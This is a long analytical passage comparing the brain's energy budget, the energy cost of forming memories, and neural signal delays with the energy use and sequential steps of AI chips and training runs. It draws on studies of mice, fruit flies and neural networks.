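The budgets estimate how much energy signalling uses, but not what the brain would lose by using less. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) tested this in adult male mice. They restricted one group's food for two to three weeks, until the mice weighed 85% of their normal weight, and let a control group eat freely. Every mouse could eat until it was full before each recording, so the experiment measured the effect of long-term scarcity rather than momentary hunger.

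The researchers recorded from single neurons in the visual cortex while the awake mice watched films of natural scenes. In the food-restricted mice, the excitatory currents at synapses were 29% smaller, and so was the calculated amount of ATP needed to reverse them. To check this, they blocked ATP production in the visual cortex and tracked the remaining ATP with a fluorescent sensor. ATP ran down more slowly in the food-restricted mice, which confirmed that their neurons were using less.

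The neurons fired at the same rate despite the smaller currents because they had compensated in two ways. Their electrical resistance rose by 22%, so the same current produced a larger change in voltage, and their resting voltage moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the threshold for a spike.

This compensation made the neurons less precise. Neurons in the visual cortex respond most strongly to edges at a particular angle. When a neuron rests closer to its firing threshold and its higher resistance amplifies random fluctuations, it fires more often in response to the wrong angle. In the food-restricted mice, the range of angles that made a neuron fire was 32% broader. A simple model in which only the variability increased predicted a broadening of 36%, so the extra noise is enough to explain the effect.

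The researchers also tested how much visual information was lost. A computer program that tried to identify the scene from the activity of many neurons could distinguish an outdoor scene from a home cage equally well in both groups, but it did worse with the food-restricted mice when the scenes came from the same environment. In a water maze, both groups learned equally well to swim towards a striped pattern at one angle and away from a pattern at another. When the researchers made the angles more alike, the food-restricted mice did clearly worse at a difference of 7.5 degrees but not at 10, and the gap at 5 degrees was not statistically significant.

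Fat cells release the hormone leptin, and its level had fallen in the food-restricted mice. Ten days of leptin supplements restored their neurons' precision even though their food was still restricted. The brain had evidently reduced its energy use in response to a signal about the body's reserves, not because it had run out of energy.

A follow-up by Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2024), *Sex-specific resilience of neocortex to food restriction*, found a weaker response to food restriction in females. It slowed ATP use in the visual cortex by 24% in males and 12% in females, and reduced neurons' selectivity for angles by 27% in males and 13% in females. Neither change in females was statistically significant. Leptin fell by 72% in males but only 28% in females, even though the researchers had to cut the females' food more to produce the same weight loss. The researchers do not rule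 out a smaller effect in females, and both measures changed in the same direction as in males, which suggests there may be one.

The food-restricted mice lost fine discrimination, but they learned the basic maze task as well as the others and did not need more training. This is the most relevant result for learning efficiency. The experiments tested only a reduction in energy. With more brain energy than normal, a mouse might see finer differences, or normal precision might already be enough for nearly everything a mouse does.

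### More power would mean more operations

Carlsmith's mechanistic estimate of the brain's computation depends on how often neurons fire, so it already accounts for the energy limit on firing. If a larger energy supply let every neuron fire ten times as often, the same method would give ten times the FLOP/s, and the total over thirty years of life would be 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e24. The brain would then have to learn ten times as much to keep the same learning efficiency per operation.

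By Lennie's estimates, a tenfold increase in firing would slightly more than double the cortex's energy use, because upkeep and maintaining the resting voltage use the same amount of energy at any firing rate. If signalling takes 70% of the energy, as Yu and colleagues estimate, the same increase would raise the cortex's energy use to about seven times its current level.

Extra energy could also support a larger brain. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40%. Twice the energy would therefore support roughly twice as many neurons. This would also increase compute, like building a larger data centre.

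### Joules per operation

The brain uses little power, but how much more efficient it is than a computer depends on how many operations it performs per second. At 1e15 FLOP/s, 20 watts works out to 2e-14 joules per operation. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives 2e-12 to 2e-16 joules per operation.

| Operation | Joules |
|---|---|
| Erasing one bit, theoretical minimum at body temperature | 3e-21 |
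| Adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip, without fetching them | 2e-14 |
| One operation in the brain, at 1e15 FLOP/s | 2e-14 |
| One 16-bit operation on an Nvidia B200 at its rated speed | 4e-13 |
| One operation on the Frontier supercomputer | 1e-11 |
| Fetching two 32-bit numbers from memory | 1e-9 |

Nvidia rates the B200, a processor AI companies used widely in 2025, at about 2.25e15 operations a second on 1,000 watts. That makes the brain about 20 times as efficient per operation, though the B200 would be more efficient at the low end of Carlsmith's range for the brain. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gave the power of Frontier, then the world's fastest computer, as 21 megawatts. Frontier's rating is for arithmetic that is more precise than the B200's and takes more energy.

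Cannell's argument about conventional computers starts from the theoretical minimum energy for erasing information, which Rolf Landauer derived. A brain operation uses about 7 million times as much energy. A separate calculation from Lennie's figure for the energy of a spike gives a similar result. Divided among 17,500 synapses, that energy is about 137,000 molecules of ATP per synapse. *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information* puts the energy from one molecule of ATP at about 29 times Landauer's minimum, so a spike uses about 4 million times the minimum per synapse. No practical machine could close this gap completely, because an arithmetic operation erases many bits, has to be fast and reliable, and has to send its result somewhere. These figures do not refute Cannell's claim that brains are near the limit, because that claim refers to practical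 machines.

Moving data uses most of the energy on chips, as it seems to in the brain. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory takes about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. AI chips reduce the energy used for fetching by applying each fetched weight to many examples at once.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether one way the brain saves energy would work in AI. In a real neuron, each branch of the dendrites can process its own inputs before the cell combines the results and sends a single output. The team built image-recognition networks from artificial neurons with such branches, keeping the number of weights and operations fixed. Networks with a quarter as many neurons, and therefore a quarter as many outputs to pass between layers, recognised images about as well as ordinary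 ones. This reduction in communication could save a developer energy, but the branches did not reduce the number of operations or help the networks learn more from the same number of weights.

Energy per operation explains only a small part of the gap in training energy between AI and the brain. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 5 megawatt-hours in thirty years, while *Catalyzing next-generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI* puts the training of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, at more than 1,000 megawatt-hours. At the B200's rated efficiency, Davidson and Houlden's assumed training run of 1e28 FLOP would take about 1.2 million megawatt-hours, more than 5 orders of magnitude above the brain. Four of those orders of magnitude come from the larger number of operations, and a little over one comes from the energy each operation takes. Real training would need more energy, because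 chips rarely reach their rated speed and data centres also need cooling.

### Is sparse activity a loss?

The energy limit could still affect learning efficiency if it forced the brain to represent information badly. Only a few per cent of neurons are strongly active at any moment, which looks like a waste of capacity.

Keeping most neurons silent reduces the total information a network can carry, but can increase the information it carries per unit of energy. Suppose that each neuron is either active or silent, independently of the others, and that a fraction *p* of them are active. The information per neuron, in bits, is then −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). This is highest, at 1 bit, when half the neurons are active, and falls to 0.19 bits when 3% are. Lennie estimated that a strong burst of spikes uses more than 100 times as much energy as keeping a neuron at rest over the same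 period. If the ratio is 100, a network with half its neurons active uses about 13 times the energy of one with 3% active, but carries only about 5 times the information. Information per unit of energy is highest when about 3% of neurons are active, which matches the optimum Lennie took from an earlier analysis by Levy and Baxter.

The same calculation works for operations. If each spike requires a fixed number of operations and a silent neuron requires none, the network with 3% of its neurons active carries about three times as much information per operation as the one with half active. By this simple measure, scarce energy pushed the brain towards using its operations efficiently. But sparse activity needs more neurons to carry the same information, so a learner with little memory but plenty of power might do better with denser activity.

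AI developers have adopted a form of sparsity even though their models have no 20-watt limit. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small networks, called experts, and a component that selects a few of them for each token. DeepSeek-V3, a language model released by a Chinese company in December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses about 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. *Beyond scaling*, a 2026 paper on how brains of different species cope with growth, compares such models to primate brains, in which a smaller fraction of neurons keep long-range connections as the brain gets larger.

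A sparse AI model resembles the brain only loosely, because it switches whole blocks of weights on and off, while the brain's activity is sparse at the level of single neurons. Developers also try to save resources, much as energy limits shaped the brain. But they measure those resources largely in operations, and they chose sparse models to get more capability from each operation. A machine that activated its whole network for every input would lose this advantage.

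An energy limit can even produce a useful way of processing information. In *Predictive coding is a consequence of energy efficiency in recurrent neural networks*, Ali and colleagues (2022) trained small simulated networks on predictable sequences of images and penalised them for using energy. Without any built-in mechanism for prediction, the networks learned to predict what came next and to suppress the expected part of the input, so that mainly surprises caused activity. Some units came to carry predictions and others errors, an arrangement that many neuroscientists also attribute to the brain. The simulations show that saving energy can lead a network to model its surroundings, but not that it helps the network learn a new task from fewer examples.

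### What removing the limit would save

Lifting the energy limit on its own would save about zero OOMs of operations. This estimate is fairly firm for a learner that keeps the same algorithm, because it follows from how forecasters count the brain's computation. It is less firm for a learner that could switch to an algorithm that uses too much power for a brain, since nobody has identified such an algorithm and measured its savings. The calculation above suggests that denser activity alone would increase the number of operations.

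No one has measured a saving in training examples either. More precise signals might help a learner pick up fine distinctions sooner, but the mice that lost precision learned their basic task at the normal rate.

More power could shorten learning by letting neurons fire faster. Raising the firing rate from about 1 spike a second to 250, the rate that carries the most information, would increase the number of signals by a little over 2 orders of magnitude. That is a generous upper limit on how much faster learning could be, because a person would still have to wait for new experiences.

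Current chips probably have no energy advantage over the brain, because they use about 20 times as much energy per operation. That figure could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction, since it depends on the estimate that the brain performs 1e15 FLOP/s. Better chips might use far less energy per operation than the brain, but that gain would come from hardware progress.

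## The energy cost of changing synapses

Learning changes synapses, which also uses energy. The signalling budgets in the previous section are mostly based on the sodium that neurons pump out, so they are little help in estimating how much energy a new memory takes. The clearest evidence comes from fruit flies, which die sooner without food and water if they have just formed a lasting memory.

### Memory and survival in fruit flies

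A fruit fly can store the same lesson as long-term memory, which requires making new proteins, or as anaesthesia-resistant memory, which does not. Anaesthesia-resistant memory usually fades within four days, according to *Reinforcement learning when your life depends on it*, a theoretical paper on when learning is worth the energy it uses. Repeated training sessions normally produce long-term memory if there are rests between them, and anaesthesia-resistant memory if there are not.

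In *A cost of long-term memory in Drosophila*, Mery and Kawecki (2005) compared how forming long-term memory and anaesthesia-resistant memory affects survival in flies. They taught flies to associate an odour with a mechanical shock, then took away their food and water and measured how long they lived. According to Alzforum, a news site on Alzheimer's research, flies with a new long-term memory died 4 hours sooner on average than control flies, a 19% reduction in survival time. The researchers also tested flies that received the odour and the shocks separately, to distinguish the effect of memory from the stress of the procedure. Forming an anaesthesia-resistant memory had no detectable effect on survival.

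If long-term memory uses that much energy, hungry flies would do better without it. *To Favor Survival Under Food Shortage, the Brain Disables Costly Memory* (Plaçais and Preat, 2013) showed that starving flies stop forming long-term memories of electric shocks. Flies were given only water for 21 hours, trained in sessions separated by rests, and tested a day later. The starved flies still remembered the training, but they appeared to use another kind of memory, called anaesthesia-resistant memory. A drug that blocks protein synthesis weakened memory in fed flies but not in starved ones, and a drug that interferes with anaesthesia-resistant memory did the reverse. Two mutant strains that cannot form long-term memory did badly when fed but as well as normal flies when starved. A meal of sugar just before training restored long-term memory.

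Plaçais and Preat then forced starved flies to form energy-intensive long-term memories. In fed flies, two pairs of dopamine-releasing neurons become active in slow waves after spaced training, which switches on long-term memory. These waves were much weaker in starved flies. The researchers gave these neurons and one neighbouring pair a heat-sensitive channel, so that a minute of warm air after each session activated them. The starved flies then formed long-term memories but survived about 30% less time without food and water than trained flies whose neurons did not respond to heat (36 flies per group). Activating the neurons without training did not affect survival, nor did activating them when odours and shocks were presented separately, so forming the memory seems to have caused the earlier deaths.

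Starvation does not stop all learning. Hungry flies still form long-term memories of odours that come with sugar, perhaps because the meal provides more energy than the memory uses. *Glia fuel neurons with locally synthesized ketone bodies to sustain memory* (Silva, Mantha and colleagues, 2022) found that neurons in a starved fly's memory centre can burn an alternative fuel, which lets the fly keep learning about dangers.

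Learning can harm wasps as well as flies. In the experiments in *No gains for bigger brains*, a single session of odour training shortened the lives of ordinary parasitic wasps and of wasps bred for large brains, but not of wasps bred for small brains.

### Energy per stored bit

In *Estimating the energy requirements for long term memory formation*, Girard, Jiang and van Rossum (2023) converted the fly results into joules in two ways.

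Girard and colleagues first looked at how much flies eat. Placais, De Tredern and colleagues had observed in *Upregulated energy metabolism in the Drosophila mushroom body* (2017) that flies double their sugar intake early in the formation of long-term memory. Girard and colleagues estimated that the extra sugar contained 42 millijoules of energy, enough to make about 20 millijoules of ATP. The standard deviation was 160 millijoules, so this figure is very rough.

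Girard and colleagues also estimated the energy used to form a memory from the flies' survival times. A fly uses about 7 microwatts. If it dies when its energy runs out, and forming a memory shortens its life by 4.5 hours, the memory took about 110 millijoules. Flies on a restricted diet use energy about 30% more slowly, which would lower the estimate to about 80 millijoules. But some flies die before their reserves run out, which would make the estimate too low. Their final figure was roughly 100 millijoules per association.

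Both methods have problems. Mery and Kawecki's control flies lived only about 21 hours, while Plaçais and Preat kept flies alive on water alone for more than 45 hours. Many flies in the earlier experiment may have died of thirst before they ran out of energy. If so, multiplying the lost hours by the rate of energy use could give the wrong figure for the energy used to form a memory, even though forming one clearly harmed the flies.

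Flies may eat the extra sugar partly as a signal to the brain, not only as fuel. Francés, Comyn and colleagues (2026), in *Aversive learning hijacks a brain sugar sensor to consolidate memory*, found that spaced training activates sugar-sensing neurons in well-fed flies, although these neurons normally encourage eating only when a fly is hungry. *When learning makes the Brain Hungry*, a summary from the team's institute, ESPCI Paris, calls this a "false hunger". When the fly then eats sugar, the neurons trigger the release of a hormone that helps to consolidate the memory. However, Placais and colleagues also saw energy use rise inside the neurons of the fly's memory centre, so some of the increase is real.

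To estimate the energy used per bit, Girard and colleagues assumed that the fly stores about 10 bits. It needs at least one bit to record whether to avoid the odour, and they allowed for more in case it stores more detail. This gives 10 millijoules per bit. A solid-state drive that writes 3 gigabytes a second on 10 watts uses about 0.5 nanojoules per bit, or 20 million times less.

### The missing energy

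Karbowski (2019), in *Metabolic constraints on synaptic learning and memory*, reached a very different conclusion by adding up the energy used by the chemical reactions that change a synapse in the rat brain. Most of this energy goes to phosphorylation, in which a cell activates proteins by attaching phosphate groups to them. Each attachment uses one molecule of ATP.

The receiving side of a synapse contains about 10,000 protein molecules. Karbowski assumed that 10% of them become highly active during plasticity, and that each of these gains a phosphate group at one to three places, 300 times a minute. This takes 310,000 to 910,000 molecules of ATP a minute, while making new proteins takes only about 3,700. In total, plasticity uses an estimated 4.0 to 11.2% as much energy as fast excitatory transmission, the main signalling between neurons, or about 1 to 9% of the cortex's total energy use.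 The estimate is sensitive to its assumptions. If 30% of the proteins were highly active, plasticity would use three times as much energy.

Girard and colleagues compared these reactions with the fly results. They used a rate of 3 million molecules of ATP per synapse per minute, which comes to 9 picojoules over an hour. A thousand synapses would therefore use 9 nanojoules. The 100 millijoules from the fly results is about 11 million times as much, a gap of seven orders of magnitude, although the preprint puts it at three. The gap grows to between seven and a half and eight orders of magnitude with Karbowski's typical rates, which are far below 3 million.

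| Process | Joules |
|---|---|
| Forming one fly memory, from survival times | 1e-1 |
| Forming one fly memory, from extra sugar eaten | 4e-2 |
| Changing 1,000 synapses for an hour, at Girard and colleagues' rate | 9e-9 |
| Changing 1,000 synapses for an hour, at Karbowski's typical rates | 1e-9 to 3e-9 |
| Writing 10 bits to a solid-state drive | 5e-9 |

By these figures, the known chemistry of a thousand synapses uses about as much energy as a drive uses to store the fly's 10 bits. Biological memory appears to use millions of times more energy than a drive only because of energy use that nobody has traced.

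Changing more synapses cannot account for the 100 millijoules. At 9 picojoules each, that would be enough to change 11 billion synapses, far more than a fly's brain contains. Karbowski may have missed a process that uses a lot of energy, since phosphorylation belongs mainly to the early phase of plasticity, which uses little. The energy might also go to extra brain activity, such as replaying the experience while the memory forms, or to changes elsewhere in the body that the control experiments did not fully rule out.

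Girard and colleagues suggest teaching flies two associations instead of one. If the energy used for learning doubles, the synapses probably use most of it. If it hardly rises, most of it doesn't depend on how much the flies learn, so dividing it by the number of bits is misleading.

### The distance that weights travel

A fly that learns only one association reverses few synaptic changes, but when a neuron stores many memories in the same synapses, learning a new one can partly reverse earlier changes. *Energy efficient synaptic plasticity* (Li and van Rossum, 2020) calculates how much energy this wastes in a perceptron, a single artificial neuron that sorts patterns into two classes.

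The perceptron picks a class according to whether the sum of its weighted inputs passes a threshold. During training, it goes through the patterns repeatedly. Each time it gets one wrong, every weight moves up or down by a fixed step, η, towards the right answer. Training stops when it classifies every pattern correctly.

Nobody knows exactly how a real synapse's energy use depends on the size of a change. Li and van Rossum assumed that the two are proportional and that strengthening and weakening use the same amount of energy. The energy is then proportional to the total distance the weights travel. If each of *K* corrections moves each of *N* weights by *η*, that distance is *NKη*. Moving each weight straight from its starting value to its final one would use the least energy.

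The patterns are random, so each weight follows nearly a random walk, and its steps up and down mostly cancel. After *K* steps it has travelled a total distance of *ηK*, but it is on average only *η*√(2*K*/π) from its starting point. The distance travelled is therefore √(π*K*/2) times the direct distance.

The number of corrections depends on how full the memory is. A perceptron can learn at most about 2*N* random patterns, and training takes longer as the number of patterns, *P*, approaches that limit. Li and van Rossum found that *K* = 2*P*/(2 − *P*/*N*)². Putting this into the previous formula gives the ratio of the energy used to the minimum:

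√(π*P*) / (2 − *P*/*N*)

With 1,000 synapses and 1,000 patterns, training takes 2,000 corrections and uses about 56 times the minimum energy. With 1,900 patterns, it takes 380,000 corrections, and each weight ends up only about 490 steps from where it started. The formula gives about 770 times the minimum energy for this case, while Li and van Rossum report roughly 900. Most of the difference is because training is not quite a random walk. In their simulations, the variance of the final weights was about 20% lower than a random walk would produce, which shortens the direct route and raises the ratio to about 860.

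This matters for brains because, as Li and van Rossum note, there is evidence that neurons in the cortex and cerebellum work close to their maximum capacity. The waste also does not depend much on the assumptions about energy use, since they found similar results when only strengthening a synapse used energy.

### Synaptic caching

Since most changes to synapses cancel out, a brain could save energy by letting them cancel before making what remains permanent. Animals can do this because some synaptic changes are temporary and use little energy. In mammals, an energy shortage blocks the lasting phase of synaptic strengthening but not the early, short-lived phase.

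In synaptic caching, which Li and van Rossum proposed, each synapse's weight is the sum of a temporary part and a permanent part. After a mistake, the learning rule changes only the temporary part, which gradually decays. When any synapse's temporary part passes a threshold, the neuron adds the temporary parts of all its synapses to their permanent parts and resets the temporary parts to zero.

Suppose the threshold is 10 steps. A random walk takes about 100 steps on average to get 10 steps from its starting point, so the synapse uses energy for 10 steps of permanent change instead of 100. A higher threshold saves more energy, until the energy needed to maintain the temporary changes outweighs the saving or the changes decay before the neuron can consolidate them. If temporary changes neither decayed nor used energy, the neuron could wait until the end of training to consolidate them and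 use only the theoretical minimum energy.

Caching also saved energy in larger networks. In a simulated network of spiking neurons, it saved 80% of the energy under the ideal assumption that temporary changes do not decay and use no energy. Li and van Rossum then trained a network with backpropagation on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. Ordinary training used at least 20 times the minimum energy. Caching removed from almost none to almost all of the excess, depending on how long the temporary changes lasted and how much energy they used.

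In a machine, caching reduces writes to permanent memory but not arithmetic, because the network still has to calculate every change. AI developers already do something similar with batching, in which a processor calculates the changes for many examples, adds them together and updates the weights once.

### Learning from fewer changes

Changing fewer synapses also saves energy. Training a network to recognise 95% of MNIST digits takes at least 1e8 weight changes. If a fly's 100 millijoules were enough for 1,000 synaptic changes, 1e8 changes would take 10,000 joules, about as much as a fly uses in 45 years.

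van Rossum and Pache (2024), in *Competitive plasticity to reduce the energetic costs of learning*, found that larger networks waste more. By their figures, making the network's middle layer 100 times as large cuts the number of images it needs by a factor of about 3, but raises the number of weight changes about 30-fold. They tried two remedies. One makes only the largest changes that each image calls for. The other restricts learning to a fixed subnetwork, in which a neuron's outgoing weights can change only if its incoming ones can. With a subnetwork, the energy for learning no longer depends on the size of the whole network, and combining the two remedies saved the most. But larger networks with a fixed subnetwork no longer learn from fewer images.

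Making only the largest weight changes saves a computer little arithmetic, because it first has to calculate all of them. Training only a fixed subnetwork could save some, because the computer can skip the calculations for weights that never change, but it still has to run the whole network on every image.

Skipping examples saves more. Ordinary training adjusts the weights even after a correct answer, to bring the network's output closer to the target. Pache and van Rossum (2023), in *Lazy learning*, had a network learn only from images that it was getting wrong or had got wrong before. A network that learned only from current mistakes stopped learning once it got every training image right, and it did worse on new images. On Extended MNIST, which has 240,000 training images, the full method matched the best accuracy of ordinary training 7.6 times as fast and learned from at most 10% of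 the images.

Pache and van Rossum later tested the method more widely, under the name mistake gating, and report 50 to 80% fewer updates in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning* (2026). The network has to be shown more images to reach the same accuracy on MNIST, but classifying an image takes much less work than learning from it. On a processor that handled one image at a time, training took half as long, and as little as about a quarter as long on blurred images.

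The gains are smaller on harder tasks. Mistake gating saved nothing when a network learned CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, from scratch, because the network got almost every photograph wrong at first and so had to learn from nearly all of them. Mistake gating helped when the network already knew seven of the ten categories and had to learn the other three. With most of its layers fixed, the network needed about half as many updates for the new categories. It also had to keep only 56,000 of 500,000 training images for further training, which reduces the storage it needs but not the number of images it has to process.

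Batching removes most of the advantage for current AI training. If a network gets 95% of images right, a batch of 100 has no mistakes only 0.6% of the time, so the computer can rarely skip a batch. Developers could build batches only from mistakes, but Pache and van Rossum call this a tough challenge, because AI training depends on constantly supplying processors with data.

### A billion bits at the fly's price

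If a person stores 1e9 bits and each takes 10 millijoules to store, the total is 1e7 joules, which a 20-watt brain uses in about six days. Over thirty years the brain uses about 2e10 joules, so storing the memories would take 0.05% of its energy.

This estimate extrapolates from flies to people, and nobody has measured the energy of a stored bit in a human brain. The fly figure could easily be wrong for people. A fly seems to spend about as much energy learning one association as its whole body uses in four hours, but people learn many things a day without a comparable increase in energy use.

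Energy wasted by weights moving back and forth could matter more. If moving the weights directly takes 10 millijoules per bit, and people learned as inefficiently as the nearly full perceptron, a billion bits would take 9e9 joules, or as much energy as the brain uses in 14 years. Applying Karbowski's share of 1 to 9% to the whole human brain gives only 2e8 to 2e9 joules over thirty years. A brain with these energy needs would have to store much less or use something like synaptic caching.

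### What cheaper changes would save

If changing synapses took no energy, the brain would use 1 to 9% less energy by Karbowski's estimate, and under 0.1% less in the example above. The exact share is uncertain, but the saving is fairly certain to be small. Even if plasticity took half the brain's energy, eliminating that use would only halve the total. So although a machine uses far less energy to store each bit, this has little effect on the total energy it needs to learn.

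The number of operations would stay the same unless the learning rule changed. Here, machines might gain more by copying the brain's ways of saving energy than by avoiding the energy demands that led to them. Learning mainly from mistakes made training about 2 to 8 times as fast (0.3 to 0.9 OOMs) in the tests on handwritten digits. Nobody has shown a similar speedup in the large, batched training runs that produce leading AI models.

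A learner that doesn't need to save energy by limiting which weights it changes might need fewer examples. The only figure for this comes from a small digit-recognition network, which needed roughly a third as many examples (a saving of 0.5 OOMs) when it was made 100 times as large, but made about 30 times as many weight changes. This would be a gain over the brain only if the brain restricts learning to small subnetworks to save energy, which is a hypothesis. Some evidence suggests that energy limits memory even in animals with enough food. Pache and van Rossum cite a 2026 experiment in which stimulating mitochondria, the parts of cells that make most of their ATP, improved memory. They do not say how many training examples this saved.

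A machine might also learn in less time, because it can train without a break, while flies need rests between sessions to form long-term memories of shocks. No experiment has shown how much of that waiting is due to the energy cost, so there is no basis for estimating the time saved.

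## Slow signals and long wires

A nerve fibre has to be thicker to carry signals faster, and a thicker fibre takes up more space and uses more energy. Most of the brain's fibres are therefore thin and slow. A signal takes several milliseconds to get from one neuron to the next, while neighbouring parts of a chip exchange signals in less than a billionth of a second.

### How long one step takes

The time a spike takes to reach the next neuron depends heavily on the axon. Thin axons in the cortex carry spikes at about 0.2 metres a second, according to *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a study of how activity spreads through a mouse's brain after a stimulus to its hand. The activity travelled up from the hand about 20 times as fast as it then crossed from the touch area of the cortex to the movement area, where its effective speed was 0.14 metres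 a second. In *Biased Inter-columnar Communication and Short-Term Plasticity in Mouse Barrel Cortex*, electrical stimulation gave similar speeds of 0.10 to 0.13 metres a second.

Many axons between brain regions are coated in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up spikes. *Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* gives a median speed of 2.7 metres a second for short human fibres. At that speed, a signal takes about 15 milliseconds to cover the 4 centimetres between the touch and movement areas. For longer connections, *Connectivity Gradient in the Human Left Inferior Frontal Gyrus* gives an estimate of 13.2 metres a second, based on stimulating patients' brains during surgery. This estimate is very uncertain because distance explained less than 5% of the variation in the delays.

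Crossing a synapse delays a signal by about 1 millisecond. Cortical neurons then typically add up their inputs over 10 to 20 milliseconds, though a strong burst of input can make them fire sooner.

| Event | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Spike travels 1 millimetre along a thin cortical axon | 5 milliseconds |
| Spike travels 4 centimetres along a short human fibre | 15 milliseconds |
| Signal crosses a synapse | 1 millisecond |
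| Neuron adds up its inputs | 10 to 20 milliseconds |
| One tick of a 2-gigahertz chip's clock | 0.0000005 milliseconds |

A reasonable estimate for nearby neurons is about 10 milliseconds per step, or 100 steps a second. A chip's clock ticks about 20 million times in 10 milliseconds, though the chip needs many ticks to do the work of a whole layer of neurons.

### Wiring a larger brain

In an axon without myelin, the speed of a spike is proportional to the square root of the axon's diameter, so doubling the speed takes an axon four times as thick, which fills 16 times the volume. Karbowski (2014), in *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design*, calculates that doubling the speed this way would also quadruple the energy use of grey matter. Myelin makes speed almost proportional to diameter, so doubling the speed of a myelinated axon takes only about four times the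 volume.

Axons already fill about a third of the cortex. Thickening them all to speed up signals would push neurons further apart, so the signals would have further to travel. Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* gives the example of the corpus callosum, the bundle of axons that joins the two halves of the brain. If it grew enough to keep larger brains equally well connected without extra delay, it would push the two halves apart and cancel the benefit.

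In larger brains, each neuron connects directly to a smaller fraction of the others. By Karbowski's estimates, the chance that one cortical neuron connects directly to another is about 7 in 10,000 in a mouse and 1 in a million in a human. Connectivity between whole areas of the cortex declines much less. An average area connects directly to 30% of the others in a mouse and about 8% in a human. In both species, a signal between two areas usually has to pass through only one other area.

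As brains get larger, most axons stay thin, while a small minority become thicker. *Difference in axon diameter and myelin thickness* notes that the thicker axons do not fully make up for the longer distances, and suggests that the remaining delay may have favoured giving the two halves of the brain different jobs. Mark Changizi, a neurobiologist interviewed by Scientific American, gives a similar explanation for the many specialised areas of large brains. Grouping neurons that work together reduces the need for long connections, so specialisation may be a way to cope with size rather than a sign of greater intelligence.

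Fast communication between brain areas seems to help people think. In one experiment with 29 healthy people, those with the most direct and fastest communication had the best working memory, the ability to keep several items in mind at once. The sample was small, and the result does not show whether faster signals would help anyone learn more from each lesson. *Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* points out that slow and fast fibres often connect the same two regions, and suggests that long delays may also be useful.

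### Sequential steps in a lifetime and in a training run

Some calculations cannot start until others have finished. If slow neurons limit learning, the most obvious reason would be that they give the brain too few sequential steps. At 100 steps a second, the brain could carry out about 1e11 steps in thirty years (about 1e9 seconds).

A large training run takes far fewer steps. Each update to the weights requires passing a batch of data forward through the network's layers and then passing the error back, and the next update can't start until the new weights are ready. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, in batches that grew to about 63 million tokens. That is roughly 240,000 updates of 122 layer steps each, or about 3e7 steps in total, while the brain has about 3,000 times as many.

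Both counts are rough. Each layer has several operations that must run in order, and counting ten per layer would raise the model's total to 3e8. Synapses may also change much more slowly than neurons fire. But even if the brain updated its synapses only once a second, it could make 1e9 updates in thirty years, about 4,000 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 made.

The training run takes far fewer steps than the brain but does much more work in each one. Training takes about six operations per token for every weight in use, so DeepSeek-V3 needed about 3e24 FLOP, or 1e17 per layer step. A brain that performs 1e24 FLOP in 1e11 steps averages 1e13 per step.

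Reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers and its developer rewards the good ones, involves longer sequences of steps because the model has to write each token before it can start the next. A 61-layer model takes 610,000 layer steps to write an answer of 10,000 tokens. If the developer ran 10,000 rounds of this one after another, the total would be about 6 billion steps, still less than a tenth of the brain's total.

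Slow signals therefore don't seem to leave the brain short of sequential steps over a lifetime. The brain and the language model learn in different ways, so the comparison doesn't rule out that extra steps would help. But it does make slowness an unlikely explanation for any large inefficiency in how people learn.

### Fewer operations in more steps

The shortage of sequential steps is more serious when an animal has to act quickly. In half a second, its brain has time for only about 50 steps in a row, so it can't use methods that reduce the total number of operations by running a longer sequence.

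Searching an alphabetical list shows how many comparisons a step-by-step method can avoid. To find one name among a million, a computer can check the middle entry, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat. This takes about 20 comparisons, but each depends on the result of the one before. A machine that compared the name with every entry at once would finish in one step but need a million comparisons. A brain could manage 20 steps in a fifth of a second, but 1,000 steps would take it 10 seconds, which is too slow to avoid a predator.

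Byrnes raised this possibility in reply to Cannell's argument that the brain is close to the practical limits of computing. He imagined an image-processing algorithm that needed far fewer operations than the brain's but had to perform 1,000 steps in order. Evolution would not have produced it, because neurons are too slow to run it in time. AI researchers might have missed it too, since they took so many ideas from the brain. Byrnes thought it plausible that long sequences of steps don't help much with images, but found it easier to imagine them helping with reasoning or planning.

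Cannell agreed that the parallel version of an algorithm tends to need slightly more operations, but objected that counting operations leaves out the energy used to move data. Parallel hardware with memory next to each processor moves data over shorter distances, so it can use less energy overall, although it needs more memory. He also compared existing chips. A conventional processor with tens of billions of transistors has a few dozen cores, while a graphics processor of similar size has tens of thousands of arithmetic units, and the conventional processor's clock is not much faster. Extra transistors therefore add a lot of parallel capacity but do little to speed up sequential computation.

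Byrnes answered that his main concern was limited time, not energy. He suggested that an AI system could combine a large parallel processor with a small, fast one for only the parts of an algorithm that must run in order. Cannell had already agreed that the brain also keeps its sequences short to reduce delay, and that this may conflict with saving energy.

Cannell's reply is strong on energy but does not rule out the saving in operations that Byrnes had in mind. Neither identified a learning algorithm that would achieve that saving. Learning is also under less time pressure than acting. A brain can take an hour to store a lesson, which is enough for 360,000 steps. Slow neurons could still affect learning indirectly, because an animal has to learn things in a form it can use within a few dozen steps. That form might require more synapses, or more examples, than one that needed a longer calculation.

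### Delays inside and between chips

Training does not make full use of chips' fast clocks. DeepSeek-V3's main training run took a little under two months on 2,048 processors. Spread over 30 million layer steps, that is about a sixth of a second per step, or 16 times as long as a step in the brain. The steps were slow because each one covered millions of tokens. Dividing the work among more processors would shorten the steps, until the processors spent most of their time waiting for data.

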